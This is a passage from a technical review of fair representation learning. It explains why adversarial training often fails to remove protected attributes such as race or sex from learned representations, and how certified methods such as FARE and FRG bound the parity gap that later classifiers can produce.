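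Song and Shmatikov's probes recovered far more than the logistic regression used in an earlier study of adversarial removal, *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017). Logistic regression is a poor probe here because it is weaker than the adversary the encoder learned to defeat.

Increasing the adversary's weight did not prevent leakage here either. For identity in FaceScrub and tweet authorship, it hurt performance on the main task and reduced leakage slightly or not at all. For race in UTKFace and review authorship, leakage increased. Song and Shmatikov also developed a stronger attack on the cleaned representations. It recovered more than the ordinary probe on all six datasets where they tried it, though only slightly more on the health records.

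One study compared adversarial training with a method that adds random noise to the representation and penalises an estimate of its mutual information with the attribute. The noise method hid the attribute better in several cases. A probe's accuracy fell to 2.3% for type of scene, against a baseline of 1.4%, and to 26.6% for age in the health records. But the noise method usually reduced task accuracy more than adversarial training did. On the photographs of people, it neither preserved task accuracy, which was 29.6%, nor hid the attribute, which a probe recovered with 82.0% accuracy.

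Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so an adversary could not have learned to predict race from the training data. When they applied these models to faces of four races, probes still recovered race with accuracies between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as for a model trained on all races. An encoder may therefore reveal membership in a group even when the data owner has no examples of that group and so cannot use an adversary to hide it.

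### Fairer decisions from representations that leak

Cerrato and colleagues used their automated search for probes in a benchmark of eight methods on six datasets. The datasets covered reoffending, bank marketing, German credit, the Adult census, and incomes in Alaska and Hawaii. The eight methods included adversarial training with gradient reversal, the prototype clusters of Zemel and colleagues, a penalty on the distance between the groups' distributions, and methods that add randomness to the representation or restrict it to a few discrete values.

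For each of 15 random splits of each dataset, the study tried 100 combinations of settings for every method. It then retrained each method with eleven values of the weight γ in the loss (1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss. This required about 225,000 model fits, nearly all in the search for settings, and produced 7,920 sets of representations. The automated probe search fitted 110,000 probes, or about 14 for each set.

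As γ increased, decisions generally became fairer, and the methods reached similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but their probe results differed. For methods with random or coarsely rounded representations, probe accuracy approached chance at high values of γ. For deterministic methods without rounding, including the adversarial one, it stayed well above chance at many or all values. On the reoffending data, the adversarial method had the best balance of accuracy and fair decisions in the benchmark, but probes could still predict the defendant's ethnicity from its representation.

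Cerrato and colleagues suggest one reason decisions can become fairer without removing the protected attribute from the representation. If group and label are correlated, a weak classifier has a smaller parity gap than an accurate one. Suppose the bank from the first section switches to a worse classifier, which approves 70% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default. Its parity gap falls from 0.14 to (0.70 − 0.40) × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.06, where the second factor is the difference between the groups' repayment rates. The bank has removed nothing from the representation.

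Two features of the benchmark limit the conclusions we can draw from it. The search chose each method's settings for task accuracy at γ = 0, so an adversarial method tuned for removal might leak less. At γ = 1 the loss doesn't include the task, so a probe may score at chance only because the representation has become useless.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same leakage in a network they trained to estimate the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue and data source. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as it should if the encoder is hiding the attributes, but a logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about them.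 Its balanced accuracy mostly declined, though not steadily, as the adversary's weight rose from 0 to 50. A nonlinear probe might have found more.

### Adversaries and flows on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison, trying to hide a patient's sex from models that detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart on X-rays. They tested standard adversarial training and a variant that also gave the adversary the diagnosis. They also used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, to reshape the vectors of men and women until the two distributions matched, either overall or within each diagnosis. The table gives the average AUROC for the diagnosis and for the best probe for sex.

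| Method | Lung fluid: diagnosis | Lung fluid: sex | Enlarged heart: diagnosis | Enlarged heart: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Adversary | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Adversary with diagnosis | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Flow, overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flow, within diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Adversarial training left sex almost as easy to recover as before. Parikh and colleagues tried eight adversary strengths with five random seeds each, and none erased it. The flows removed far more of the information about sex and lowered diagnostic AUROC by at most 0.01. But their standard version is harder to use in practice because it applies a different transformation to each group and so requires every patient's sex as an input.

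The adversarial model's own decisions became more equal, with a parity gap of 0.07 for lung fluid against 0.15 after ordinary training (assuming both sets of runs used the same mix of patients). Its diagnostic AUROC did not fall, so a weaker classifier is not an obvious explanation. Under the same bell-curve assumption as in the audits, a probe AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.88, so someone else could use the same vectors to build a classifier with a parity gap of about 0.75. The corresponding gap for the flow that matched the overall distributions is about 0.17.

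### Cases in which removal held, or nearly did

The best result for adversarial training on the tweets comes from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. They replaced the original encoder with BERT, a larger language model, and added a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the adversary. The encoder and scrubber learned to make the adversary's predictions uncertain. New probes then had the following accuracies.

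| Attribute | Without adversary (%) | With scrubber (%) | Possible parity gap with scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68.5 | 50.8 | 0.02 |
| Age | 60.1 | 54.7 | 0.09 |
| Race | 81.2 | 58.2 | 0.16 |

After adversarial training, new probes could recover almost no information about gender, and accuracy on the mention task was unchanged at about 90%. Probes could still recover race, and accuracy on the sentiment task fell by 3.5 points.

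The probe's accuracy of 54.7% shows that some information about age remained. The paper's main results use the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive guesses that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The F1 score for age was 50.5, close to the 50 for random guessing, but F1 can be low simply because a probe favours one group.

The success with gender was also fragile. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on 120,000 training tweets labeled for both gender and age. The probe's F1 score for gender was 69.3 without any adversary and fell only to 64.2 with an adversary for gender, compared with 48.6 with that adversary in the main experiment. Adding an adversary for age reduced it to 54.4. The probe was a standard small neural network with default settings, so other probes or settings might have recovered more in every case. The protection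 also applies only to the scrubber's output. In the main experiment, a probe on the BERT layer beneath the scrubber still predicted gender with an F1 score of 62.3.

Parikh and colleagues tried 51 configurations of various methods on the lung fluid task, with one training run each, and found a few more successes. A configuration passed if the probes for sex stayed close to chance under a strict criterion. The table shows the range of AUROC across each method's configurations for some of the methods.

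| Method | Diagnosis | Sex | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0 of 1 |
| Compression only | 0.83 | 0.55–0.80 | 0 of 3 |
| Prototype clusters | 0.83–0.84 | 0.61–0.76 | 0 of 3 |
| Flows | 0.77–0.84 | 0.56–0.85 | 0 of 6 |
| Several adversaries | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52–0.77 | 1 of 3 |
| Matching the groups' distributions | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 | 1 of 5 |
| Penalty on statistical dependence | 0.77–0.82 | 0.52–0.62 | 1 of 5 |
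| Random noise and distribution matching | 0.80–0.81 | 0.50–0.54 | 3 of 3 |

The distribution-matching method used maximum mean discrepancy, a distance computed from the averages of many features of the vectors in each group. Both this method and the penalty on dependence passed only when the representation had two dimensions. The strongest setting with several adversaries passed on the test patients but had missed the criterion on the development patients, so it is borderline.

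As a control, the vectors were passed through a narrow layer with no attempt to hide sex. This compression alone reduced the probe's AUROC to as little as 0.55 and left diagnosis at 0.83. Some of the other methods' effect may therefore come from having fewer dimensions rather than from their fairness objectives. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

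The noisy representations passed every time when the researchers released a single random vector per patient, but failed when they released several vectors for the same patient or the average vector without the noise. Someone who receives several random vectors for the same patient can average them to cancel much of the randomness. This also matters for the random methods that did well in Cerrato and colleagues' benchmark, because a hospital that recomputes a patient's vector at every visit would be releasing several of them. The hospital could store one vector and reuse it, but would then have to ensure that no other copy of the patient's record ever passed through the encoder.

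## Why information survives the adversary

A new probe can predict the protected attribute better than the adversary did because the adversary was poorly trained, or because the information remains in a form that the adversary's kind of classifier can't detect. A more basic problem is that many encoders can't delete information about the protected attribute, so training only makes it harder to find.

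### An adversary that is always behind

The adversary learns from vectors that change with every update of the encoder, so its accuracy may be low only because it hasn't yet adapted to the current vectors.

The earlier example of two weights that circle their solution shows how this can happen. Let w be how strongly the encoder marks the group, with a negative sign if it gives group 1 the lower numbers, and let v be the adversary's weight. The adversary does better than guessing when w and v have the same sign and worse when their signs differ. As the weights circle the point w = v = 0, they spend equal time in each state, so the adversary's average advantage over guessing is zero. But w is zero at only two moments in each circle. If training stops at any other moment, a probe can learn a weight with the same sign as w and recover the group.

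The tweet experiments support this explanation. Elazar and Goldberg gave the probe the same architecture and training tweets as the adversary, so its higher accuracy must come from how it was trained. They also tried restarting the adversary at intervals, and training it alone for several epochs before its gradients reached the encoder. Both remedies failed, but the failures don't contradict the explanation, because neither shows what a fully trained adversary would have achieved. Training the adversary first helps only until the encoder begins to change, and restarting it leaves it further behind the encoder.

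### Limited capacity

An encoder can also encode information in a form that one type of classifier can't use but another can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trained representations against several families of neural networks and then attacked each representation with every family. They used the Adult data, the German credit data and a set of health records. Each family usually extracted the least information from the representation trained against it.

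Olijslager and colleagues found a similar pattern in voice embeddings. As they raised the adversary's weight, linear probes became clearly worse at predicting gender and accent, but nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic information. Parikh and colleagues tried a method that hides sex only from linear classifiers. Linear probes then scored close to chance, while the best nonlinear probes reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91.

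A difference in capacity can't explain the result on tweets, because the probe was no more powerful than the adversary. Larger adversaries didn't reliably help there. Knobbout suggests this is because a network with many parameters needs more batches to converge, so it may never become competent if its training alternates with the encoder's.

Both problems may have contributed to one of the largest gaps on record. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) used artificial data in which each group's points lie on a rolled-up sheet, with one sheet slightly shifted. The parity gap measured with the adversary was at most 0.05, but a deeper network trained afterwards produced a gap of 0.79.

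### Rare words, swapped parts and overfitting

Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words carried some of the remaining information about race. Their encoder has an embedding matrix, which stores one vector for each word, and a recurrent network, which combines these vectors in order. Training changes a word's vector only when the word appears. In 166,000 tweets, the vector for a word found in one tweet in 10,000 gets about 17 updates per epoch, compared with 1,660 for a word found in one tweet in 100.

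To test this, Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times, training a new probe each time. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 of the 10,000 development tweets, and their shared answer was right for 776 of these. If the probes had guessed independently at random, at least nine would have agreed on only about 215 tweets. Elazar and Goldberg also found that words in the consistently classified tweets, such as "Bestfrand", were significantly rarer in the training data than words in tweets that split the probes evenly.

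This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Unusual spellings are both rare and typical of a dialect, so they might reveal race even if every word received the same number of updates. The comparison also left out words that appeared in both sets of tweets. If the evenly split set was larger, as seems likely, words found only in the consistent set would tend to be rarer for that reason alone.

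A second analysis combined parts of two encoders, one trained without an adversary and one trained against five. The table shows how accurately a new probe predicted race.

| | Embeddings, no adversary (%) | Embeddings, five adversaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no adversary | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Recurrent network, five adversaries | 59.3 | 54.8 |

If the encoder trained against five adversaries is given the other encoder's recurrent network, the probe's accuracy rises by 13.0 points, to 67.8%. If it is given the other encoder's embeddings instead, accuracy rises by only 4.5 points. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the leakage comes mainly from the recurrent network, so rarely updated word vectors can be only part of the cause. The 67.8% accuracy also shows that the embeddings trained against the adversaries still contain plenty of information about race, which another recurrent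 network can expose. The experiment shows where adversarial training reduced leakage more clearly than it shows where the remaining leakage came from. The mixed encoders could still predict sentiment, with accuracies of 65.4% and 60.9%, compared with 67.5% and 63.8% for the originals.

There is strong evidence against overfitting as the main reason the information survives. If the encoder had learned to remove race, gender and age only from its training tweets, a probe trained on some of those tweets should score 50% on the rest. In the four experiments it scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, about as high as on the development tweets or higher.

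### Features that the task needs

The encoder minimises a combined loss, so it may keep information about the group when that information helps with the task. Suppose removing the remaining group information would lower the adversarial part of the loss by 0.02 but raise the task part by 0.03. Keeping it would then give the lower combined loss, even with a perfect adversary. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves for linear classifiers that, under certain conditions on the data, the combined loss is lower for a representation that keeps some of the unwanted features than for one that keeps none. Paul and colleagues mention correlations between group and task, along with limited capacity, as likely reasons for the leakage in their study of mice.

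Correlation with the task label can't explain the tweet results, because every combination of label and group was equally common. It is also an unlikely explanation for Song and Shmatikov's face data, where the association between race and gender was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Song and Shmatikov suggest that different tasks rely on the same basic features. When they compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict race or identity, they found that the lower layers learned very similar features early in training. They argue that there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face but not its race.

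In another experiment, an adversary on the first layer reduced accuracy for gender by 45 points, while one on the last layer reduced it by only 0.9. One would expect this difference if the tasks share basic features. But halving the adversary's weight shrank the first-layer drop in accuracy to 1.7 points, so unstable training may also be responsible for the larger drop.

### One-to-one encoders

Cerrato and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on how well anyone trains the adversary. Let X be a person's record. If the encoder is deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that different records always get different vectors, then

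I(Z; A) = I(X; A).

The representation contains exactly as much information about the group as the original record does. If the number of possible records is finite, the proof takes four steps.

1. Write f for the encoder. Each vector f(x) comes from exactly one record x, so the vector and the record are equally common: P(Z = f(x)) = P(X = x).
2. Anyone who knows the vector could in principle work out the record. The probability of belonging to group 1 is therefore the same given either: P(A = 1 | Z = f(x)) = P(A = 1 | X = x).
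3. Averaging the remaining uncertainty over everyone gives H(A | Z) = H(A | X).
4. Mutual information is the initial uncertainty H(A) minus the remaining uncertainty, so it is also the same.

The total variation distance doesn't change either. Within each group, the share of people with vector f(x) equals the share with record x, so the differences between the groups stay the same. A lender can apply any rule based on the records to the vectors by looking up which record each vector came from. If the raw records allow a parity gap of 0.70, the vectors do too, however long the encoder trains against an adversary.

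The theorem explains why information about the protected attribute remains in the representation. It doesn't explain why a probe does better than an adversary of the same type, because training can still reduce what a particular classifier recovers.

### Where the theorem stops applying

Cerrato and colleagues state the theorem for networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid. They also claim that different records get different vectors even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, which is wrong for continuous inputs. Every linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs gives some different inputs the same output. For example, the layer z = x₁ + x₂ gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Such a layer can remove the attribute completely. In Zhang and colleagues' example, where the measurement u is one unit higher on average in group 1 and r is the group, u − r has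 the same distribution in both groups.

The claim can hold when the number of possible inputs is finite. For example, z = x₁ + √2·x₂ has a different value for every pair of whole numbers. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain that a network with one-to-one activations keeps a finite set of inputs distinct for almost all weights, even if its layers get narrower. Census records consist of categories and whole numbers, so this result applies to them.

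With continuous measurements, the finite version doesn't prove that anyone could recover the attribute for new people. In a sample of 1,000 people, u − r will almost certainly be different for everyone, so someone with a list of these values and the matching groups could look up each person. The mutual information within the sample is therefore as high as it can be, but the list doesn't help with anyone outside the sample.

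*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, training doesn't lead a standard transformer language model with smooth activations to the rare weights that give different inputs the same hidden vector. The researchers also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no two with the same final hidden vector. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent, so training against an adversary would need its own proof.

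ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. It is not one-to-one, because −1 and −2 both become 0. A wide enough ReLU layer can still preserve all the information in its input. For example, a layer that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) turns 3 into (3, 0) and −3 into (0, 3), and subtracting the second number from the first recovers x. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to be one-to-one on all inputs. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) explains that a random layer with n inputs loses information by merging nearby inputs wherever fewer than n neurons are active.

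Mapping different records to the same representation hides the group only if it makes the two groups' distributions more alike. Cerrato and colleagues replaced tanh, which is one-to-one, with ReLU, which maps all negative inputs to zero, in the adversarial method, and their automated probes still recovered the protected attribute. Adversarially trained encoders therefore don't leak the attribute only because they are one-to-one.

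Computers also map different inputs to the same output by rounding. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so inputs of 20 and 30 give the same output.

The theorem also does not apply to the normalizing flows that hid sex well in X-ray models, but for a different reason. Each group has its own one-to-one map, so a man and a woman with different X-rays can receive the same vector.

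### Information that is hard to extract

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between information that exists and information that someone can use with an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so the two have the same mutual information with anything the message reveals. A reader without the key still learns almost nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors:

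I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z).

H_V(A | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that predictors in V can achieve using Z, and H_V(A) is the lowest they can achieve without it. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z) is ordinary mutual information. In the earlier three-value example, predictors that could not separate values 2 and 3 could use less than half of the mutual information.

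Processing a vector can't increase its ordinary mutual information with an attribute, but it can make more of that information usable, as decryption does. Song and Shmatikov's stronger attack does this. They trained a new network to predict the attribute from the original inputs, learned a transformation from the cleaned vectors to that network's features, and trained a probe on the transformed vectors. The probe's accuracy in predicting race from faces rose from 53.3% to 59.4%, not far below the 62.2% for a model trained without an adversary. For a new face, the transformation received only the cleaned vector, so that vector must have contained the information the first probe missed.

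Nikolaou and colleagues can recover a prompt exactly if they have the model and the hidden vectors for every token at one layer. Their algorithm tries possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the known vector. The last token's vector alone also determines the prompt in principle, but they leave recovering it efficiently from that vector to future work. In the hospital audit, a linear probe could barely predict race from the last token's vector, but if this result carries over to that model, the same vector identifies the entire medical note.

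An auditor can also miss information because it has too little data. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove this with an extreme case. Suppose, for example, that there are a million equally common records, each assigned to a group by a coin toss, and the encoder gives each one a different representation. Someone who knew the group for every record could produce a parity gap of 1. An auditor with 10,000 labelled examples has data on only about 1% of the records and must guess the rest, so its expected accuracy is 0.505, which suggests a gap of 0.01. A lender with the same amount of data could do no better, so the theoretical limit of 1 greatly overstates the gap that lender could produce.

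### What noise and rounding change

Suppose a representation is a single number: 1 for applicants with a good payment history and 0 for others, plus 0.001 for anyone who lives in the district from the first section. That district contains 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. Suppose also that half of each group has a good payment history, regardless of address. The possible values are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001.

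The third decimal place reveals the district, so a lender can still produce a gap of 0.70. A typical neural-network probe might miss such a small difference. More training might shrink it from 0.001 to 0.000001, but as long as the four values remain distinct, the largest possible gap is still 0.70.

Rounding to one decimal place turns 0.001 into 0 and 1.001 into 1. Half of each group then has the value 0 and half has the value 1, so the largest possible gap is 0. Random noise has a similar effect. If the data owner adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, a result of 1.004 is almost equally likely to have come from 1 or from 1.001. For noise with standard deviation s much smaller than 1, the largest gap is 0.70 × (2Φ(0.001/(2s)) − 1), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

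| Released number | Largest possible parity gap |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 |
| With noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.27 |
| With noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Rounded to one decimal place | 0 |

In every row, the lender can still tell good payment histories from bad ones, because 0 and 1 are far apart compared with the noise.

Rounding and noise can erase the difference between the groups only after training has made it small. If the encoder had added 0.3 for the district instead of 0.001, neither this rounding nor this noise would have hidden it. The encoder's outputs also need a limited range, because multiplying them by 1,000 before adding the noise would make the district visible again.

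On their artificial data, Gitiaux and Rangwala found that a method with added noise reduced the gap produced by a new classifier from 0.79 to 0.13, close to the method's own estimate of 0.08. Noise may not explain the whole reduction, because they also replaced the adversary with a direct estimate of each group's distribution. The original data was also reconstructed less accurately, with the error rising from 0.09 to 1.19.

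## Representations with a guaranteed limit on the parity gap

A data owner who sells vectors needs an upper limit on the parity gap that any buyer could produce, but a probe gives only a lower limit on the largest such gap. A certificate is an upper limit that covers every classifier trained on the representation and holds with a stated probability. To compute one, the owner has to put an upper limit on the best possible adversary's success from a finite sample of people.

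### What a certificate must do

Jovanović and colleagues set five requirements for a usable certificate.

- It holds with a stated probability for the sample the owner has. A limit that is right on average over many samples may be badly wrong for this one.
- It allows for the size of that sample, instead of relying on an estimate that becomes accurate only as the sample grows without end.
- It makes no assumptions about how the data is distributed.
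- It covers every later classifier, not only one family such as linear models.
- The owner can calculate it on real data, and it comes out below 1, since a higher limit rules nothing out.

The limit on the parity gap given by the best adversary's balanced accuracy meets the third and fourth requirements. But McNamara, Madras and their colleagues could not calculate that accuracy for a neural encoder, so they trained a network in place of the best adversary.

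The stated probability applies to one certificate at a time. If an owner computes 95% certificates for 20 encoders and publishes the lowest, the chance that it is too low can be well above 5%. The owner can avoid this by choosing the encoder first and certifying it on fresh data, or by computing each of the 20 certificates at 99.75% confidence.

### How FARE works

FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) uses an encoder with only k possible outputs, so the best adversary's balanced accuracy is a sum of k terms. The owner can estimate each term by counting people.

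The encoder is a decision tree, which splits people by one feature at a time (over 24 or not, for example) until each person is in one of k cells. Everyone in a cell gets the same vector, made up of the cell's median for each numerical feature and its most common value for each categorical one. The tree chooses each split to minimise

(1 − γ)·G_Y + γ·(0.5 − G_A),

averaged over the two new cells in proportion to their size. G is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p). For G_Y, p is the share of the cell with a positive label, and for G_A it is the share in group 1. The first term favours cells in which most people have the same label. The second is lowest when both new cells keep the old cell's mix of groups. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

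For the certificate, let q be group 0's share of the population, qᵢ its share of cell i, and pᵢ the share of all people who are in cell i. Then

BA(h*) = Σ pᵢ · max(qᵢ / 2q, (1 − qᵢ) / 2(1 − q)).

Jovanović and colleagues limit this sum in three steps, with a total error probability of 0.05.

1. The training data gives a lower limit on each group's share of the population, and so an upper limit on 1/2q and 1/2(1 − q). This step may fail with probability 0.005.
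2. The validation data, which played no part in building the tree, gives an upper limit on each group's share of each cell. These come from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for a proportion at any sample size. Multiplying by the limits from step 1 gives an upper limit tᵢ on each cell's term. The error probability of 0.04 is shared among the cells.
3. The test data shows how common each cell is. The owner averages tᵢ over the n people in the test data and adds a margin, (largest t − smallest t) × √(ln(1/0.005) / 2n). By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the result with probability at most 0.005.

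If the final figure is S, the certificate is 2S − 1.

### A certificate for three cells

Suppose the tree has three cells and the groups are distributed over them as in the earlier three-value example, so the largest possible parity gap is 0.20. The owner has data on 20,000 people for training, half from each group, and on 10,000 each for validation and testing (invented figures).

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
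|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, validation data | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Group 1, validation data | 1,750 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| Share of the larger group | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.667 |
| Upper limit on that share | 0.607 | 0.569 | 0.688 |
| Upper limit t on the cell's term | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.702 |
| Share of the test data | 0.425 | 0.275 | 0.300 |

Based on the training data, each group makes up at least 49.0% of the population, so the multiplier in step 2 is 1.020. The average of t over the test data is 0.633. The margin adds 0.002, so S is 0.635 and the certificate is 0.27.

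The certificate exceeds the true worst case by 0.07, of which about 0.02 comes from uncertainty about the groups' sizes and about 0.04 from uncertainty about the cells. The certificate would be about 0.43 with a tenth of the data in every set and about 0.22 with ten times the data.

### FARE's certificates and accuracy

More cells preserve more information about each person but leave fewer people in each cell, which widens the intervals. Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of cells under three settings, which differ in γ, in the minimum cell size, and in the share of data kept for validation.

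| Setting | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 3 | 0.735 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fair | 50 | 0.777 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 0.786 | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 0.805 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accurate | 3 | 0.786 | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accurate | 50 | 0.812 | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the last setting, increasing the number of cells from 3 to 50 raised accuracy by 2.6 points and more than doubled the certificate, while the measured gap fell. The two can move in opposite directions because the certificate limits the gap for every classifier that uses the cells, including the most unfair one, while the measured gap comes from a single classifier trained for one task.

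The main experiments used US census data and the health insurance records. The census task was to predict income, with sex as the protected attribute. For the insurance records, the protected attribute was age above or below 60. FARE's most accurate encoders lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy compared with the original data. One FARE run on the Californian census data took 3 seconds, compared with 19 to 57 minutes for four neural methods.

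On the health records, a classifier trained on one representation had an accuracy of 79.3% and a measured parity gap of 0.262. The certificate for that representation was 0.391. The researchers trained 24 more classifiers on it, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had gaps below the certificate. Some classifiers trained only for accuracy had a larger gap than the first classifier.

The certificates were much looser when the researchers reused FARE's health representations for five new tasks. Among representations with a measured gap of at most 0.20, the most accurate ones had certificates ranging from 0.48 to 0.73. On one task, lowering the certificate from 0.55 to 0.12 reduced accuracy from 74.4% to 69.5%. A hostile buyer could therefore still do a lot of harm with some representations that look acceptable on an ordinary task.

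The certificate procedure works for any encoder with a fixed, finite set of outputs. Jovanović and colleagues tried k-means, a standard clustering method, but it ignores group membership and gave much worse results than the tree. Trees suit tables of features, but images and text would need a different encoder that still sorts people into few enough cells to count.

### How FRG tests an encoder

With FARE, the owner learns the certified limit only after training. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the owner choose the limit in advance. The owner sets a maximum parity gap ε and an error probability δ, and FRG returns either an encoder that has passed a test or the message "No Solution Found".

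1. Split the training data into a large part for building the encoder and a small part for the test. The experiments used 90% and 10%.
2. On the large part, train an encoder to preserve as much of each record as possible, subject to an estimated parity gap below ε. An adversary provides the estimate and takes between one and ten training steps for each new version of the encoder. FRG widens the confidence interval at this stage so that the encoder is more likely to pass later.
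3. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary on its vectors, still using only the large part. This adversary is a probe in the sense used so far.
4. Run the adversary on the small part. Pair each member of one group with a member of the other and record the difference between the two guesses.
5. Compute a confidence interval for the average difference, which estimates the adversary's parity gap. Release the encoder only if both ends of the interval are within ε of zero.

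Suppose we test 1,000 pairs, and the adversary guesses "group 1" for 54% of group 1 and 46% of group 0. The estimated gap is 0.08. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.043 to 0.117, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.12 but fails if ε is 0.10.

If an encoder fails the test, FRG does not test another on the same data, because with repeated attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by chance.

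The encoder is a variational autoencoder, which draws each vector at random from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the person's record and group. The owner therefore needs to know each person's group to produce a vector.

### Whether FRG covers every later classifier

FRG's theorem covers every later classifier only if the adversary in the test is the best possible one. Luo and colleagues state this assumption and two others: the people in the data are independent draws from one population, and the sample is large enough for Student's t-test, which they use for the interval. In practice they approximate the best adversary with a trained neural network.

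The t-test accounts for sampling error but not for a weak adversary. In the three-value example, the weaker adversary has a gap of 0.15, although the largest possible gap is 0.20. With 10,000 pairs, the upper end of that adversary's interval is about 0.16, so the encoder would pass at ε = 0.18. More test data would only narrow the interval around 0.15. FRG thus computes a reliable upper limit on the gap of one particular adversary, but a buyer may be able to achieve a gap above that limit.

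The test is still clearly better than using the adversary's accuracy at the end of adversarial training, because it uses a separate probe and data from people who were not in either network's training set.

Luo and colleagues also tried a version without an adversary. It uses the mutual-information bound of Gupta and colleagues, so it limits the parity gap of every later classifier if the statistical assumptions hold. On the Adult data, limiting the gap to 0.2 required the mutual information between the representation and sex to be at most 0.0044 nats. The tightened bound, which replaces Δ with 2Δ, would allow about 0.018 nats.

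Both figures are too low to allow a useful representation, because the quantity that FRG can calculate is an upper limit on *all* the information in the vector about a person's record and group. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats. This version kept the parity gap near zero, but its predictions were poor, and Luo and colleagues judge it impractical.

### FRG against six other methods

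Luo and colleagues used Adult and the health records, with gender as the protected attribute, and Californian census data, with five categories of marital status. The six other methods included FARE, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, and the method of Gupta and colleagues. They trained each method on 20 random samples per setting, with δ = 0.1. The limit ε ranged from 0.04 to 0.16 on the first two datasets and from 0.16 to 0.48 on the third.

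FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs and kept the parity gap within ε in at least 90%, including when a downstream classifier was trained to predict the protected attribute. Every other method either exceeded ε in at least 10% of runs or predicted less accurately than FRG. Several met the limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data.

Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%, since even if all 20 succeed, the true rate could still be 14%. The later classifiers were neural networks, like FRG's own adversary, so a different kind of probe might recover more.

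FARE also kept within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε and its AUROC on the task was usually lower. Luo and colleagues count the loose certificates against it, but part of the looseness comes from covering every classifier. FRG avoids that part by assuming that its adversary is the best.

Strict limits can also make FRG's representations useless. With ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01 on Adult, FRG never returned an encoder when it widened the interval by a factor of 1.5 or less. At factors of 1.75 and 2 it usually or always returned one, but the AUROC for predicting income was 0.59. At higher factors the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

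### Calculating the best adversary from known densities

Fair normalizing flows (Balunović et al.) give each group its own invertible encoder, which lets the owner calculate the density of each vector in each group. If the record is a single number x with density p(x), the density of its vector z is p(x)·|dx/dz|. For longer vectors, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces dx/dz.

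Suppose x is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0 and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in group 1. The encoder outputs z = x for group 0 and z = (x − 1)/2 for group 1. In group 0, z = 0.5 comes from x = 0.5, where the density of x is 0.352. In group 1, it comes from x = 2, where the density of x is 0.176. Multiplying by dx/dz = 2 gives a density of 0.352 for z in group 1 as well. The two densities match at every value of z, so even the best adversary can only guess the group.

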